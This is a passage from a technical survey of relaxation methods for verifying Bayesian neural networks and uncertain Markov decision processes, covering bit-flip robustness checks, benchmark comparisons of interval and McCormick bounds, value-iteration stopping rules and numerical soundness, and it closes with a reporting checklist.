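∏ⱼ [ Φ((uⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ) − Φ((lⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ) ]

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose a network outputs wx − w, where the weight w is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and the output must be at most 1 for every x in [1, 2]. The network meets this requirement exactly when w is at most 1, which happens with probability 0.977. Linear bounds prove the requirement for all w in the box [−1, 1], which has probability 0.954. Interval propagation gives an upper bound of 3 on this box, so it cannot prove the requirement there. The widest box centred at zero for which it can is [−1/3, 1/3], with probability 0.495. Adding the boxes [1/3, 2/3] and [−4/3, −1/3] raises the total to 0.905. Using more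 boxes can therefore make up for a looser relaxation, at least with one weight.

In 2020, Wicker and colleagues compared the two relaxations on a network for avoiding mid-air collisions with one hidden layer of 512 units. Linear bounds were slightly tighter than intervals but took about five times as long to compute. For the property that the network always advises a descent in certain situations, intervals gave a lower bound of 0.974 in 136 seconds, and linear bounds gave 0.980 in 723 seconds. For the corresponding property about climbing, intervals gave 0.970 and linear bounds gave 0.987.

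They also tested image classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For a network with two hidden layers of 512 units, the average lower bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks. However, each pixel could change by only 0.001, compared with 0.025 for networks with one hidden layer.

A sample of weights can also be used to prove that many networks are unsafe. If the output range of a box lies entirely outside S, every network in the box violates the requirement. In 2023, Wicker and colleagues added an upper bound on the probability of safety, which is 1 minus the total probability of such boxes.

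### Why boxes fail in high dimensions

If the weights are independent, the probability that they all lie in a box is the product of the probabilities that each lies in its range, so it shrinks quickly as the number of weights grows. A normally distributed weight lies within three standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.9973. If every weight has that range, the box has probability 0.76 for 100 weights, 0.07 for 1,000, and about 2 × 10⁻¹² for 10,000.

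Widening the ranges to five standard deviations raises the probability that all 10,000 weights fall within them to 0.994, but the wider box gives a looser output range. Adding additional narrow boxes does not help much, because each one contains almost none of the posterior.

In 2023, Wicker and colleagues divided the inputs of another collision-avoidance system into 1.8 million regions. For 74% of these regions, they report that a network drawn from the posterior is safe with probability above 0.98. They used five boxes per region, each extending 2.5 standard deviations from the sampled weights. Under the formula above, five such boxes would have a total probability below 0.0001 even for a network with only 1,000 weights, and they report using networks with about 5,000 parameters. The reported settings therefore cannot produce the reported bounds. This problem does not affect their results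 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a training method that represents the posterior by a finite collection of sampled networks. Each box is then a single network, and its probability is its share of the collection.

Making a network certifiable can also reduce its accuracy. On a two-class traffic-sign task, Wicker and colleagues could not certify any image with a normally trained network, although it was 98% accurate. Training for robustness made certification possible but reduced accuracy to 72%.

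### Averaging over the weights one layer at a time

A Bayesian neural network usually makes a prediction by averaging the outputs of all networks in the posterior. Certifying this average differs from bounding the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe, because the average can be correct for every input in T even if many individual networks make mistakes.

The box method can also bound the average output. It multiplies each box's probability by the lowest output within the box, adds the results, and assumes the lowest possible output for the rest of the posterior. If the boxes cover 90% of the posterior and the correct class gets a score of at least 0.8 in all of them, the average score is at least 0.72.

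This bound uses the worst weights in each box, although the effects of high and low weights partly cancel when the output is averaged over the weights. Suppose the output is wx, where w has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. The average output is x, but a box extending three standard deviations either side of the mean allows outputs from 0.7x to 1.3x.

Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, avoid this loss by taking the average over one layer's weights at a time. Their method works backwards, as dynamic programming does in a Markov model. Let V(x′) be the average final output when the next layer receives x′. The average from the current layer is then

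average over W of V(φ(Wx))

where W contains the current layer's weights and biases. Because V already includes the later layers, only W is random in this step. For a given x and normally distributed weights, each unit's weighted sum z is also normally distributed, with some mean m and standard deviation s. The average ReLU output then has an exact formula:

mΦ(m/s) + (s/√(2π)) exp(−m²/(2s²))

This expression is convex in x, so any tangent bounds it from below. Linear functions also bound it from above. Repeating this step for every layer gives bounds on the average prediction. The method uses different linear functions in different regions because a normal distribution has unbounded support, and one linear function would be too loose over the whole space.

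Adams and colleagues compared BNN-DP with an earlier method by Berrada and coauthors, which cuts off each weight's distribution a few standard deviations from the mean and takes the worst case over the weights that remain. The table shows the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the average prediction for networks with 256 units in each hidden layer on a robot-arm dataset.

| Hidden layers | Input radius | BNN-DP | Earlier method, cut at 3 standard deviations |
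|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.040 | 24.7 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.968 | 2,716 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 69.5 | 21.9 million |

BNN-DP gives much tighter bounds than the earlier method and covers the entire posterior. The earlier method leaves out everything beyond the cut, and with two hidden layers of 48 units, a cut at three standard deviations keeps only 0.1% of the posterior. However, the gap between BNN-DP's upper and lower bounds grows more than a thousandfold from one hidden layer to three, even though the input region is 20 times narrower.

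On convolutional image classifiers, the earlier method certified robustness to somewhat larger changes than BNN-DP did (for example, 0.00122 per pixel instead of 0.00065 on pictures of clothing). But it took 319 seconds on average, compared with 3.7 for BNN-DP, and its guarantee again covered only part of the posterior.

Splitting the space into more regions can tighten BNN-DP's bounds, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of units per layer. Two regions per hidden layer were enough in almost all the experiments. Adams and colleagues do not compare their results with the box method's. They note that Wicker and colleagues' 2020 paper certifies a different property, and that dividing the weight space into boxes works only for small networks or small variances.

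### Flipped bits in stored weights

Many devices store weights as integers of 8 bits or fewer and multiply them by a fixed step size when the network runs. Flipping a single bit can change a weight considerably. For example, flipping the sign bit of a stored 85 turns it into −43. An attacker can sometimes cause such errors by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory.

Zhang and colleagues developed a tool that checks whether a network's classification stays the same under any such change to a single parameter, for every input in a region. Checking each changed network separately is slow. If up to four bits may flip, an 8-bit parameter can change to 162 other values, so a network with 109,700 parameters has almost 18 million changed versions.

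The tool instead replaces the parameter with a range that covers all its possible values. If the parameter is 85 and one bit is flipped, the possible values are −43, 21, 69, 81, 84, 87, 93 and 117. The tool treats −43 separately and uses the range [21, 117] for the rest, because a single range from −43 to 117 would include many impossible values and linear bounds are looser when a weight can have either sign. If the tool cannot prove the property for [21, 117], it splits the range into [21, 69] and [81, 117], and keeps splitting as long as necessary.

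When the changed weight w is in [a, b] and multiplies a ReLU output x, the product lies between ax and bx. Replacing w with its limits loses no precision when the weight appears in only one product, because its worst value is then always a or b. Zhang and colleagues expect much looser bounds for convolutional networks, where the same weight appears in many products.

If some parameters remain unproved, the tool lists their possible values in a mixed-integer program. For ReLU networks, solving this program either proves that no single change succeeds or finds one that does, unless the solver runs out of time.

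Zhang and colleagues measured the benefit of the ranges on a sample of parameters in each of 28 networks, the largest with about 6 million parameters. With 8-bit weights, checking every change separately took about 488 GPU hours, and the range method took about 15. The range method proved safe every parameter that the slower method did, and a few more.

They then checked all the parameters of smaller networks. The tool reached a definite answer in all 2,160 tasks on 12 MNIST networks with up to 52,460 parameters. The next table shows the results for larger MNIST networks and for another collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xu, with a one-hour limit per task.

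| Network | Tasks | Proved safe | Harmful flip found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 hidden layers of 100 units | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
| MNIST, 5 hidden layers of 100 units | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |
| ACAS Xu, 6 hidden layers of 50 units | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |

In the MNIST rows, every timeout occurred with the largest input region. The range method proved at least 98% of the collision-avoidance networks' parameters safe on average for every property, but the networks were still mostly unsafe because one vulnerable parameter is enough to make a network unsafe.

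The list of unproved parameters is also useful for defence, because it includes every vulnerable one. Protecting only those parameters, for example with integrity checks, takes fewer resources than protecting all of them. The list has to be computed for each network, since vulnerable parameters were most common in the early layers of the collision-avoidance networks but in the middle layers of the small MNIST networks.

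These networks are larger than those in Meyer's test partly because only one parameter changes at a time, so the relaxation handles one uncertain weight instead of thousands. Allowing two parameters to change would require checking about 6 billion pairs in the network with 109,700 parameters. Giving every parameter a range would cover all those pairs without checking each one separately, but every weight would then be uncertain at once.

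## Measuring conservativeness and cost

A relaxation can fail in practice because its bound is too loose or because it takes too much time or data. To measure looseness, researchers compare the relaxed bound with an exact answer, calculate the difference between worst-case and best-case values, or work out how much of the parameter space a method can decide. They also measure computing time and the number of samples used. Papers define "relative gap" with different formulas, so readers need the formula to interpret a reported percentage.

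### The gap to an exact answer

When the exact worst case is available, conservativeness can be measured as the difference between it and the relaxed bound, divided by a reference value. Suppose the exact worst-case probability of success is 0.73 and a relaxation gives 0.65. The difference of 0.08 is 11% of the exact value and 12% of the relaxed value. It is also 30% of the exact failure probability, 0.27, so the same bound looks almost three times as loose if the requirement is stated as a limit on failures.

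The choice of reference value matters more when the loss is large. The table shows three interval relaxation results from Schnitzer and colleagues' 2025 study of independent components.

| Domain | Exact value | Relaxed value | Gap ÷ exact | Gap ÷ relaxed | Larger ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.04 | 0.004 | 90% | 900% | 10 |
| Stock Trading | 8.81 | 1.91 | 78% | 361% | 4.6 |
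| Chain | 1,019.70 | 6,355.96 | 523% | 84% | 6.2 |

Higher values are better in Aircraft and Stock Trading, so a loose bound is too low. The value in Chain is an expected number of steps, so a loose bound is too high. Dividing the gap between the relaxed and exact values by the exact value gives at most 100% for a non-negative reward, but the result has no upper limit for a cost. Dividing the gap by the relaxed value limits the result for a cost but not for a reward. Dividing the larger value by the smaller one treats rewards and costs alike.

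The paper defines its relative gap as the gap divided by the relaxed value, but most of its printed figures are divided by the exact value instead. For example, it reports 31% for Stock Trading with less uncertainty, while its definition would give 44%. Its largest figure, 900% for Aircraft, does follow the definition. All gaps to exact answers below are fractions of the exact value.

### Width, coverage, time and samples

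When states share parameters, the exact worst case is usually impractical to compute, so Schnitzer and colleagues (2026) measure the width between bounds instead. They fix a policy, compute its worst-case and best-case values over the relaxation, and divide the difference by the policy's value in the true model. In one betting game, the bounds are 14.4 and 65.3 coins and the true value is about 27, so the relative gap is 188%. Dividing by the lower bound instead would give 353%, and dividing by the upper bound would give 78%.

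The width of the bounds reflects both relaxation error and uncertainty about the parameters. Limited data leave many parameter values plausible, and these lead to different results, so even an exact method would give a positive width. Widths can therefore be compared only between methods that use the same data. The width also depends on the best case, which does not affect a guarantee.

For methods that split the parameter space, such as that of Heck and colleagues, a natural measure is the share of the space decided, which is the combined volume of the boxes with a definite answer divided by the total volume. For the valve procedure with separate copies of θ and a limit of 0.35, one box decides nothing, two equal boxes decide half the range, and four decide all of it. With a limit of 0.5, one box is enough. The share depends on the limit and the number of boxes as well as on the relaxation.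 It is not the probability of getting an answer for a learned system, whose single true θ may lie in the undecided part.

Computing time consists of constructing the relaxed model, including any linear programs needed to prepare it, and solving it, which is mostly value iteration. The distinction matters when checking many properties of the same model, because construction is then needed only once.

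The number of samples needed for a given guarantee measures the combined conservativeness of the uncertainty sets and the relaxation. A looser relaxation can often reach the same guarantee, but it needs narrower intervals and therefore more data.

### Seven domains with independent components

In 2025, Schnitzer and colleagues compared vertex enumeration, McCormick envelopes and the interval relaxation on seven domains. They started from known probabilities and let each component's probabilities vary by up to 0.025. They built all three methods into PRISM and used Gurobi for the linear programs.

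In Aircraft and Drone, the value is the probability of reaching a target without a collision or crash. In Stock Trading, it is the total reward over 20 steps, and in SysAdmin, it is the reward for keeping ten networked computers running for 15 steps. In the other three, it is the expected number of steps until two processes reach the end of their chains (Chain), two agents cross a slippery grid (Frozen Lake), or a ring of 11 processes stabilises (Herman).

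| Domain | Exact value | Interval value | Interval gap | Enumeration (s) | McCormick (s) | Intervals (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.73 | 0.65 | 11% | 2,535.8 | 43.7 | 6.1 |
| Drone | 0.69 | 0.63 | 9% | 2,125.8 | 190.7 | 90.2 |
| Stock Trading | 25.43 | 17.60 | 31% | 67.6 | 67.5 | 16.0 |
| SysAdmin | 50.70 | 46.66 | 8% | 66.7 | 64.1 | 34.1 |
| Chain | 331.34 | 451.28 | 36% | 778.1 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
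| Frozen Lake | 216.01 | 242.05 | 12% | 1,018.4 | 105.9 | 67.7 |
| Herman | 20.64 | 23.82 | 15% | 11.0 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

The McCormick value matched the exact value to the printed precision in every domain, as it did at five other uncertainty radii between 0.01 and 0.1. McCormick was 58 times as fast as enumeration on Aircraft and 102 times as fast on Chain, but had almost no speed advantage on Stock Trading or SysAdmin. In SysAdmin, each computer is either running or not, so each component has only two vertices to enumerate.

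The interval relaxation was the fastest method in all seven domains, but its gaps ranged from 8% to 36%. They grew quickly with the radius:

| Domain | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.04 | Radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 3% | 25% | 90% |
| Drone | 3% | 16% | 53% |
| Stock Trading | 13% | 47% | 78% |
| SysAdmin | 3% | 11% | 17% |
| Chain | 12% | 70% | 523% |
| Frozen Lake | 4% | 24% | 437% |
| Herman | 5% | 29% | 155% |

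Since more data means a smaller radius, the choice of relaxation matters most when data are scarce. A loose relaxation can also lose its speed advantage. On Frozen Lake with radius 0.1, the interval relaxation took 1,283 seconds and McCormick took 316. The interval bound was 2,798 steps instead of 521, and value iteration probably needs more rounds when the worst case takes longer to finish.

### Samples needed for the same guarantee

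The same study also learned models from simulated trajectories, with an overall confidence of 99.99% and ten random seeds. Schnitzer and colleagues first ran flat learning, which ignores the components, for 1,000,000 trajectories. They then counted how many trajectories each factored method needed to match the resulting guarantee:

| Domain | Guarantee to match | L1 sets | Intervals | McCormick |
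|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.50 | 300,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Frozen Lake | 72.84 steps | 120,000 | 36,000 | 16,000 |
| Stock Trading | 3.90 | 550,000 | 150,000 | 70,000 |
| SysAdmin | 35.34 | 750,000 | 45,000 | 13,000 |
| Drone | 0.07 | 9,600 | 21,000 | 1,300 |

On Aircraft, learning the components separately with the interval relaxation reduced the number of trajectories needed by a factor of 10. Switching to McCormick reduced it by a further factor of 1.7. The intervals learned from this smaller dataset were about 1.3 times as wide, but McCormick still reached the same guarantee.

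The L1 column is for the method that puts balls around the observed frequencies and adds their radii. This method needed the most data of the factored methods in four domains, but on Drone it needed less than half as much as the interval relaxation. McCormick needed 770 times fewer trajectories than flat learning on Drone, but the target was a guaranteed success probability of only 0.07, which is too low to be useful. The ratio could be quite different at an acceptable target.

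The relaxation that needed fewer samples sometimes took longer to compute. On Aircraft, McCormick reached the target with 40,000 fewer trajectories than the interval relaxation, but took 290 seconds instead of 130. The interval relaxation is the better choice here if a simulator can supply trajectories with little time or expense, but if each trajectory requires a real flight, avoiding 40,000 flights matters far more than saving 160 seconds.

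Trajectory counts are also hard to compare between domains because trajectory lengths differ. In Aircraft, 60,000 trajectories of 15 steps contain up to 900,000 transitions, while in Frozen Lake, 16,000 trajectories of 100 steps contain up to 1.6 million.

### Six domains with shared parameters

In 2026, Schnitzer and colleagues tested the relaxations for shared parameters on six domains, each in three sizes. They sampled 100,000 trajectories with randomly chosen actions, set the confidence to 0.999, and stopped any run after two hours. The baseline was an interval model with pooled counts for identical expressions.

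The table shows the worst-case and best-case values for one model from each domain, with the total time. The values are success probabilities in Aircraft and Mars Rover, final numbers of coins in the two betting domains, the cost of winning or losing a customer in Engagement, and the travel time of an underwater vehicle in Glider.

| Model | Baseline intervals | Parameter-wise | Expression-wise | Local |
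|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 5,463 states | [0.670, 0.814], 4 s | [0.618, 0.828], 5 s | [0.719, 0.767], 6 s | [0.725, 0.761], 47 s |
| Betting Game, 50 rounds | [14.4, 65.3], 3 s | [25.8, 28.7], 6 s | [25.8, 28.7], 8 s | [25.8, 28.7], 2 s |
| Engagement, 1,994 states | [38.4, 49.3], 5 s | [16.6, 5422], 4 s | [39.8, 45.0], 1 s | [39.8, 45.0], 2 s |
| Mars Rover, 191,868 states | [0, 0.797], 92 s | [0.177, 0.833], 137 s | [0.488, 0.515], 115 s | Timed out |
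| Glider, 357 states | [41.1, 44.6], under 1 s | [42.4, 42.9], under 1 s | [42.5, 42.8], 1 s | [42.5, 42.8], 37 s |
| Parallel Betting, 10 rounds | [26.4, 40.6], 3 s | [29.7, 34.5], 3 s | [31.1, 32.9], 6 s | [31.1, 32.8], 117 s |

The clearest gain is on Mars Rover. From the same data, the expression-wise projection raises the lower bound on the success probability from the baseline's uninformative 0 to 0.488 and takes only 23 seconds longer. On the largest rover model, the lower bound rose from 0 to 0.599. Construction took 111 of the 2,306 seconds, so almost all the time went into value iteration, which the baseline also needs.

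On Engagement, the parameter-wise projection produced a range of [16.6, 5422], far wider than the baseline's. The five parameters in this domain are weights that must sum to 1. A box around the plausible weights does not enforce this constraint, which probably explains the wider range. Intersecting the result with the baseline intervals would have kept the bounds at least as tight as the baseline's.

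The expression-wise and local projections both timed out on Parallel Betting with 20 rounds. This model has 185,209 distinct expressions, so the expression-wise projection requires 370,418 linear programs. Solved one after another, they would have to average under 20 milliseconds each to meet the two-hour limit. The parameter-wise projection gave [25.4, 31.7] in 666 seconds, compared with [13, 110] from the baseline in 21 seconds. The parameter-wise projection was therefore the most useful method here, although it did worst on Engagement.

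Using the local projection instead of the expression-wise one rarely changed the bounds much. On the largest Aircraft model, it raised the lower bound from 0.754 to 0.769 but took 4,464 seconds instead of 883. It was clearly faster only on Betting Game, which has two parameters and therefore few corners to list.

The study also tried ellipsoids of plausible parameter values instead of regions built from intervals. The local projection of an ellipsoid timed out in every domain. With the expression-wise projection, ellipsoids usually gave wider bounds, such as [35.6, 53.2] instead of [39.8, 45.0] on Engagement. On the largest Aircraft model, however, the ellipsoid gave narrower bounds, [0.768, 0.844] instead of [0.754, 0.850].

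In a separate experiment, each method guided its own data collection by choosing actions that looked best under the most favourable plausible model. The local projection then reached some guarantees with up to ten times fewer trajectories than the baseline. This figure combines two effects, because a tighter model gives a better bound from the same data and also steers sampling towards more useful data. The table isolates the first effect because every method there used the same trajectories.

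### Limits of the evidence

Exact baselines exist only where enumeration finishes. The longest enumeration in the 2025 study took 86 minutes, so McCormick's 0% gap was measured only on problems that enumeration can also solve. McCormick is most useful when there are millions of vertex products and no exact value is available to check it. The gap is also not always 0%. In an earlier example with three components and two outcomes each, the McCormick bound was 0.78 and the exact maximum was 0.74.

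The 2026 study has no exact baseline for the shared parameters, but testing permitted parameter values can still give an upper bound on the relaxation's loss. Suppose a relaxation guarantees a success probability of 0.719, and a search finds a permitted parameter value at which the same policy succeeds with probability 0.730. The true worst case lies between the two, so the relaxation loses at most 0.011. Reporting both numbers would show how much a tighter relaxation could still gain.

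The 2026 table also evaluates the policy that is optimal in the true model, a policy that a user could not know in advance. The results therefore show how well each relaxation certifies a good policy, while the data-collection experiment tests the policies that the methods find.

The same three researchers developed the methods and chose the benchmarks, several of which they adapted. For example, they added a second agent to Frozen Lake to give it independent components, and they created Mars Rover by making an existing vehicle model larger and more varied. These changes are reasonable for testing a method, but they do not show how often real systems have the structure the method needs. The researchers used PRISM for every method, which makes the comparison fairer, but the methods might rank differently on speed in other implementations.

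All the learning experiments used a simulated true model that fits the assumed structure, with independent components in the 2025 study and probabilities that follow the given expressions in the 2026 study. Neither study measures what happens to the guarantees when these assumptions are wrong. Ten random seeds also cannot confirm a confidence of 99.99%, because all ten runs would succeed with probability 0.90 even if the guarantee failed in 1% of runs.

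Small differences in time are weak evidence that one method is faster than another. For the parameter-wise projection on the smallest Mars Rover model, the time is 137 seconds in one table of the 2026 paper and 51 in another, with identical bounds. Variation of that size could account for a difference between 92 and 115 seconds, but not for the factor of 58 on Aircraft.

### When value iteration may stop

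A sound relaxation can still produce a wrong answer if the program stops too early. Many programs stop value iteration when the values change by less than a small tolerance between rounds. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain that the result can still be arbitrarily far from the true value.

Suppose a device attempts a task. At each step, it succeeds with probability 0.0005, breaks with probability 0.0005, and otherwise tries again. Its probability of eventually succeeding is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0 and gives 0.0005 after one round. With a tolerance of 0.001, it stops there. With a tolerance of 0.000001, it stops after about 6,200 rounds at 0.499, so the error is still about 1,000 times the tolerance.

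This error is dangerous for some properties but not others. The values start at 0 and approach the true probability from below. If the requirement is a minimum probability of success, 0.499 is a safe lower bound. But the device also breaks with probability 0.5, and the same computation gives 0.499 for that. A program would then wrongly accept a requirement that the device break with probability at most 0.4995.

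For discounted rewards, the remaining error is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the largest change in the last round. With γ = 0.99, a change of 0.001 leaves an error of at most 0.099, which can be added to the result for an upper bound or subtracted for a lower one.

Without discounting, interval iteration, also called bounded value iteration, can compute a lower and an upper bound together. For the device, it starts one sequence at 0 and another at 1, applies the same update to both, and stops when they are close enough. Reaching a difference of 0.000001 takes about 13,800 rounds, but the true value is then certain to lie between the two bounds.

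The upper bound can stay too high if the agent can wait forever. Suppose the agent can either wait in a state or leave it, and leaving succeeds half the time. The highest probability of success is 0.5. But if the upper bound starts at 1, each update gives waiting a value of 1, so the bound never falls. To make the bound converge, Meggendorfer and colleagues first merge each group of states in which the agent can stay forever into a single state and remove the option of waiting.

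This merging requires every distribution in an uncertainty set to allow the same next states, so it does not work for learned intervals that include zero. For sets with flat faces, Meggendorfer and colleagues give a different method for maximum total reward and shortest paths. For minimum total reward and long-run averages, their guaranteed methods may take exponentially more computation.

According to Meggendorfer and colleagues, both PRISM and IntervalMDP.jl, another solver for interval models, use a stopping rule without a guarantee. Their own program computes both bounds, to a precision of 0.000001. On four interval models, it took between 0.7 and 2.2 times as long as PRISM:

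| Model | States | Two-sided bounds (s) | PRISM (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewire | 46,878 | 78 | 111 |
| Frozen Lake | 22,500 | 52 | 25 |
| Lake Swarm | 20,736 | 60 | 68 |
| BRP | 217,155 | 88 | 40 |

The two programs gave the same values on these models, so the simple rule often works, but it doesn't guarantee a correct result. If the 2025 benchmarks used PRISM's usual rule, the step counts for Chain, Frozen Lake and Herman could be slightly too low. That error would be in the unsafe direction, because the step counts are meant to be upper bounds.

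### Rounding errors and solver tolerances

Computers store most probabilities approximately, usually to about 16 significant digits. Each update can add a rounding error, and a value close to the threshold can end up on the wrong side. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by rounding every operation down for the lower bound and up for the upper bound. The true value then stays between the bounds, and the total rounding error is at most the distance between them.

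Programming mistakes are another risk. Kohlen and colleagues mention that the published pseudocode for one sound algorithm has an omission that affects only one of 78 benchmark models. They therefore used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to verify their implementation down to low-level code. On 49 benchmark instances with between 1 million and 100 million states, the verified program was about as fast as unverified ones. The proof covers the bounds but not the software that reads and simplifies the model beforehand. The program also handles only ordinary MDPs, not robust ones.

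One can check a solver's answer instead of verifying the solver itself. Suppose the solver returns 0.51 as an upper bound on the device's probability of success. One more update gives 0.999 × 0.51 + 0.0005 = 0.50999, which is no higher than 0.51, so the bound is valid. For 0.49, the update gives 0.49001, so the check fails. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) develops such checks for lower and upper bounds, with a formally verified checker. Lower bounds need extra evidence that the process cannot avoid the target forever.

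These certificates contain a bound for every state. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) contrasts them with Farkas certificates, which prove only that the value at the initial state meets a given threshold. A Farkas certificate is enough for a single requirement, but a new threshold may require a new certificate.

Verifying a robust model also requires a reliable answer to every inner problem. Gurobi's default settings, which the 2025 study used, allow a solution to violate a constraint by up to 0.000001. In Chain, the worst-case value is about 331 steps, so an error of 0.000001 in one probability could change one update's result by about 0.0003 steps. Over an expected 331 steps, such errors could add up to about 0.1 steps. This is far less than the interval relaxation's gap of 120 steps, but it matters if the requirement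 is a limit of 331.4 steps.

One can remove this dependence on the solver by using its multipliers, the weights with which the constraints combine to prove the bound. For the two-component machine, the probability of exactly one failure is p + q − 2h, where h is the probability that both fail. The proof combines three constraints:

| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| h ≥ 0.3p + 0.6q − 0.18 | 2 |
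| p ≤ 0.6 | 0.4 |
| q ≥ 0.1 | 0.2 |

Multiplying the inequalities by their multipliers and adding the results gives p + q − 2h ≤ 0.58. Anyone can check this sum in exact arithmetic without trusting the solver. If the multipliers are slightly wrong, recomputing the bound from them gives one that is slightly looser but still sound.

The same care applies to linear programs used to build the relaxation. If a solver returns 0.7999999 as the highest plausible value of a parameter when the true limit is 0.8, the resulting interval excludes permitted models. Rounding each lower limit down and each upper limit up by more than the possible error avoids this.

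### A checklist for reporting a result

- State the property, the threshold, and whether the reported number is a lower or an upper bound. Give the number itself as well as any percentage.
- Describe the uncertainty set. If it comes from data, give the confidence level, the number of transitions, and the rule for deciding when to stop sampling.
- List the structural assumptions, such as independent components, shared parameters or known support, and any test of them.
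- Name the relaxation precisely. For McCormick envelopes, include the order of multiplication and say whether the program contains the sum and marginal equations.
- Give the formula for every relative gap and say whether its reference value is exact, relaxed or taken from a simulated true model. If no exact value exists, report the worst real model that a search could find.
- For a share of the parameter space, give the threshold, the number of boxes and the time limit.
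- For sample savings, state the guarantee that each method had to reach, and use a level that would be useful in practice.
- Report construction and solving times separately, with the hardware and the variation between runs. Include timeouts, memory failures and bounds that were worse than the baseline.
- State the stopping rule, the final distance between the lower and upper bounds, the solver tolerances and the direction of rounding. If the margin to the threshold is smaller than the possible numerical error, report the requirement as undecided.
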